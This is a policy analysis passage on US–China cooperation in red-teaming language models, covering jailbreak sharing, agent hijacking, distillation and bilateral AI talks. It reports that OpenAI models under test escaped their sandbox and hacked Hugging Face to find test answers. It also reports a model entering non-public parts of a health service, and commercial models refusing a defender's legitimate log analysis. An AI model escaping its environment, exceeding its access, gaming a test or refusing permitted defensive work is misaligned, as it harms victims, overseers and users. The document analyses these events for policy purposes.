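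Putting the clearing house in a neutral country might reassure Chinese developers, but it wouldn't help researchers in China. The 2021 rules would bar them from using a clearing house in Singapore just as they would one in Pittsburgh. They could take part only if the Chinese government made an exception or ruled that jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities.

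## Shared safety knowledge or national competition

Sending a jailbreak to a foreign developer can protect that developer's customers, but it also gives people abroad a working attack that may succeed on models made in the sender's own country. Disagreements about cross-border red-teaming are mostly about which effect matters more. The risk depends largely on what the testers share, because a success rate is far less dangerous to pass on than a working jailbreak.

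### What sharing could achieve

Supporters of sharing point out that models have flaws in common, as CERT/CC's 2025 notice and Wu and colleagues' study both showed, so a developer in California can learn something about its own product from a test of Kimi.

It may not learn much, though, because attacks in the hijacking competition transferred mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. If jailbreaks behave similarly, a technique that works on Claude will probably work on Kimi, but one that works on Kimi may not work on Claude. Chinese developers would then gain more from an exchange than the best-defended American ones. Americans who worry about misuse of Chinese models would see that as the reason for the exchange, while those who worry about Chinese competition would see it as a drawback.

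Defences can also be easy to copy. DeepSeek published the instructions for its own filter, and Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models with UK AISI's software. Supporters of sharing often cite a Cold War precedent, the permissive action link, a device that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both sides wanted to prevent an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

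In this precedent, the United States could explain the lock without handing over a key. Sharing a new filter design is fairly similar, but sharing a jailbreak report is not, because a useful report usually includes a working attack that may also succeed against American models.

The remaining argument is that a rival's unsafe model endangers everyone. Criminals in any country can download GLM-5.3, so people outside China also have an interest in its safeguards. But refusals trained into an open-weight model stop only people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

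Protection against agent hijacking should last longer than protection against jailbreaks. People who run an agent want it to resist hijacking, so they have no reason to remove the protection. If a foreign tester reported a hijacking flaw and Z.ai fixed it in its next set of weights, the fix would keep working in downloaded copies. For open-weight models, reports about hijacking may therefore do more lasting good than reports about jailbreaks.

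### What sharing could cost

Politicians use test results to make political arguments, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and two House committees did with US government findings on Chinese models. A Chinese developer that expects a result to support a ban has little reason to help the testers. Keeping results secret would be a poor solution, because a hospital deciding whether to install GLM-5.2 needs the same figures. Testing US and Chinese models in the same way and publishing the full method would help more.

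Safety research can also make models more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can teach it Communist Party ideology just as well as safe behavior. A developer could also use a test of hacking ability as training material. RAND's commentary adds that better "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage people to drive faster, for example if a somewhat safer but still unreliable model is put into a military system. Similarly, American officials withheld the nuclear locks from Pakistan partly because they feared that having the locks would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

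RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress accelerates. This is a better reason to withhold a training method than a jailbreak report, which helps a developer see what to fix but is little help in building a stronger model.

Publishing a working attack helps every attacker, which is a reason not to publish its text but not a reason to avoid telling a foreign developer privately. Private notice also carries a risk when the developer is Chinese, because the developer must report any jailbreak that counts as a vulnerability to China's industry ministry within two days.

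### Which parts of red-teaming could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues identify three kinds of danger in cooperation. Cooperation may advance dangerous capabilities, either everywhere or mainly in the rival country. It may expose sensitive information. It may also give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in a jointly built system.

They then compare four areas of work. They think two are relatively suitable for cooperation between rivals: methods of verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols such as safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident. The other two, shared infrastructure and evaluations (including red-teaming), seem harder to them, but they do not tell governments to avoid either.

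"Red-teaming" covers too many activities for one verdict, however. The table applies the three headings to each of them separately.

| What the two sides share | Help with capabilities | Sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates and a general description | Very little | Very little | Low |
| A working jailbreak | Little | May expose a weakness in the sender's own models | High until developers fix it |
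| Test tasks for hacking or weapons | Could guide training | May contain expert knowledge | Depends on the task |
| Joint tests of unreleased models | May reveal ways to get better performance | Safeguard designs and test systems | Tampering or theft |
| Deadlines, report forms and severity scales | None | None | One side may write rules that favour its companies |

The last row contains much of what a cross-border reporting system needs. American and Chinese officials could agree, without exchanging any attacks, that a developer should acknowledge a report within a week, or that every success rate should come with the number of attempts.

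Verification could also help. A Chinese team that reaches GPT-5.2 through a reseller can't prove which model it tested, and OpenAI has no reason to believe the team. Bucknall and colleagues suggest research on audits whose reported results others can check. If a developer could certify that a set of answers came from a particular model, readers would not have to trust the reseller. But the developer would have to cooperate, and it might not want to certify a jailbreak of its own product.

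RAND recommends starting with low-risk topics such as risk management and incident reporting. It considers regular contact valuable even without an ambitious project, because earlier contact between experts had made it easier to share the nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. The United States might also learn from China. When RAND published the commentary in January 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still debating how such a system should work.

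Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, goes further. In *China Daily*, he argued for joint red-team testing alongside joint research and incident reporting. Castro says the two countries can cooperate on technical safety without having the same laws, and that doing so would reduce duplicated work and prevent accidents.

RAND and ITIF disagree less than they seem to, because a joint test need not use secret material. Agent hijacking would be a better subject for a test between the United States and China than false or biased content, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as a way to avoid sensitive subjects. Such content is itself a sensitive subject between them, since CAISI counts agreement with Communist Party narratives as a fault and Chinese law requires models to uphold "core socialist values". Hijacking could harm customers in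 both countries, and CAISI has already used 31 publicly available attacks to test GLM-5.2. Testers in Beijing and Washington could run the same attacks on one open-weight model from each country and compare their results before publishing.

Chinese academics have publicly supported some of this work. The International Dialogues on AI Safety brings together Western and Chinese scientists, and its conveners include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Participants at its meeting in Venice raised verification as a possible area of cooperation. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

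China's own rules, however, limit sharing. Besides the 2021 ban on sending unpublished flaws to most foreigners, two ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the ministries justify the proposal by saying AI technology could escape control or spread improperly. They also promise to allow normal international exchanges. If the final list covers methods for testing or securing models, a laboratory in Shanghai might need a licence to share a defence that it can publish freely today.

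### When testing looks like distillation

American companies have accused Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. China's commerce ministry has rejected the accusation against Moonshot, one of those developers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

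Red-teamers do some of the same things as distillers. An automated search for jailbreaks sends many similar requests, often through programmatic access. A team in mainland China can't open an ordinary Claude account, so it may use a reseller, whose other customers may include distillers.

A company that looked only at the number of requests might reliably catch a distillation campaign of 13 million exchanges, but it would have trouble telling a small campaign from a large safety test. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 of the distillation exchanges to DeepSeek. The public hijacking competition involved over 250,000 attempts, or about 19,000 for each of its 13 models, and CrowdStrike sent 30,250 requests to each model in its study of insecure code.

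A developer can also misread the content of the requests. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, and such grades can help train another model. But safety researchers also use models as judges. *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, by a Beijing team, used GPT-5.4 this way. A request to grade an answer looks much the same to the developer whether the sender will publish the grade or train on it.

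Distillation and red-teaming differ mostly in how the answers are used afterwards, which the developer can't see. A distiller usually wants many good answers on useful subjects, while a tester wants to know whether the model refuses and can discard each answer once a judge has marked it. A jailbreak test should therefore contain an unusually high share of refusals, but so would a criminal's attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

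Much of the harm from this uncertainty falls on foreign testers. A company that suspects distillation may close an account halfway through a study, leaving the results incomplete. If it quietly gives suspected distillers less useful answers instead, the testers will measure a version of the model that ordinary customers never see. Both risks give an honest team another reason not to report its findings to the developer, since the report would reveal the team's account.

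Developers could reduce the problem by offering registered research accounts. A university would state the purpose of a test and the number of requests, and promise not to train a model on the answers. The developer could limit the volume and label the traffic, much as Anthropic already does with HackerOne addresses in its bounty. A distiller could still pose as a researcher, but a cap of, say, 20,000 requests would limit what it could take. Chinese universities would still need an exception to Anthropic's regional ban.

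American testers of Chinese models rarely face this difficulty, because they can download the weights and send as many requests as their own computers can handle.

### Effects that someone has documented

OpenAI retrained filters and corrected settings after UK AISI's reports on the company's biological safeguards. This is the clearest case of a developer changing a product after a foreign finding, but it involved allies working under an agreement.

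The documented fixes between the United States and China mainly address ordinary security problems, such as DeepSeek's exposed database. No developer in either country has publicly credited a jailbreak test from the other with a change to its model's weights. DeepSeek has not said why its August version of V4 Pro was safer than the one FAR.AI had attacked.

There is more evidence of researchers working together. Bucknall and colleagues found that, in data from before 2023, China had been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since overtaking Britain in 2017. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, and the figures do not show whether any joint paper led to a defence in a commercial product. Shared testing tools have a more visible effect. For instance, Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of the British toolkit makes its results easier for foreigners to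 repeat.

In their November report, the House committees used a test of a Chinese model to argue for restrictions, but the report is not a law. Of the tests in these cases, only Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 led directly to a government cut-off, and all the parties involved were American.

### Hugging Face turns to GLM-5.2

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that usually block dangerous cyber work. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the American model-sharing company. They were looking for the answers to the test and found them in Hugging Face's production database.

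Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring system, which used a language model. Its security team then had to work out what the attacker had done from logs that, according to SC Media, contained more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face writes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first sent the logs to commercial frontier models. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then analyzed the logs with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which it says took hours instead of days.

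Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, the stricter filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the export order may have contributed to the refusals, though nobody has shown that this filter, rather than an older one, blocked Hugging Face's requests.

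Fortune (2026) reported the switch to GLM-5.2 on 20 July. A day later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026), Hugging Face's security team had already contained the intrusion when GLM-5.2 began the forensic work. But *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (AsiaOne, 2026) and *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) credited the Chinese model with stopping or containing the OpenAI agent.

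Many Americans took the episode as a warning about their own safeguards. AsiaOne describes fears that restrictions on cybersecurity work would push customers towards Chinese competitors. ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) connected the episode to the debate over restricting Chinese models, since a ban could have removed the tool that Hugging Face used. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stressed that Hugging Face had tried American models first and turned to the Chinese one only because the American models' guardrails blocked its work.

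Chinese coverage was similar in substance but emphasized the irony more. On the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 龙's *震惊硅谷！OpenAI模型“失控越狱”，入侵HuggingFace“抄答案”，智谱GLM 5.2临危救场* asked whether American guardrails were protecting users or holding back defenders. It repeated a joke that anyone attacked by OpenAI has to use a Chinese model, because Claude won't help. *Science and Technology Daily* was more sober and, as EconoTimes notes, used the breach to discuss how defenders could spot dangerous behaviour by groups of agents.

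Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to check it before an emergency. That way, a filter can't lock them out, and stolen passwords and attack data stay inside the company. The advice had nothing to do with nationality, since a sufficiently capable American open-weight model would have served equally well.

The episode also makes the government tests of GLM-5.2 harder to interpret. CAISI had found that the model readily built exploits when the request was not openly malicious. Both attackers and defenders such as Hugging Face could use that permissiveness. Testers who count every answer about hacking as a safety failure would give a model no credit for helping the victim of a real attack. A fairer test would include requests from defenders and count wrongful refusals against the model.

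### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks did not resume until 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to a new round of AI safety talks |
| 20–21 September | Negotiators discuss AI during trade talks and propose an alert system for incidents |
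| 25–26 September | Both governments announce a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 10 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the American agenda |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen without announcing a specific safety mechanism |

Washington's reasons for talking have been partly competitive. In May, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent doubted that there would be any discussions if China were ahead. He wanted to put American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for Americans to attend, but it gives Chinese officials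 a reason to say little about flaws in Chinese models.

The September agreement grew out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the proposed alerts would cover AI incidents that threaten national security, and that accusations of AI theft were among the obstacles. The distillation dispute therefore affects the diplomacy as well as testers' accounts.

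Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The statements that followed were short. Both governments promised to discuss risks and benefits and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson repeated that Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

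Bessent came closest to discussing red-teaming in his November speech, when he said he expected the United States and China to compare how they review advanced models before deployment. Comparing methods could be useful, for example if CAISI and a Chinese institute explained how they choose test requests and check their judges. But it would require much less cooperation than testing a model together or giving the other side access to one.

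The incident channel, as officials have described it, does not cover flaws either. It is for incidents such as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and neither government has publicly proposed telling the other about flaws such as a universal jailbreak that a researcher has found but nobody has misused. A channel between governments would also be a poor way to send working jailbreaks, because intelligence services would receive them before the developers who could fix them did. Governments could more safely warn each other that a flaw exists and say how serious it is, while the finder sends the details to the developers, perhaps through a system like FLARE-AI.

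The rules are unclear even for incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what the recipient should do. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Such a mistake could easily happen. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether an American company's model had acted by accident or on orders.

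A useful first rule would therefore cover tests that go wrong. If a model under test reached a computer in the other country, the government of the country running the test would warn the other government within hours, say that a test was the cause, and name a technical contact. Neither side would have to reveal a jailbreak or a safeguard's design. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, but warns that distrust could hinder even those.

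In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security, while Trump opposed global rules that could "stifle" the technology. The next round of the dialogue was due that month. By 5 December, neither government had announced a joint test of any model or a procedure for reporting unfixed flaws.
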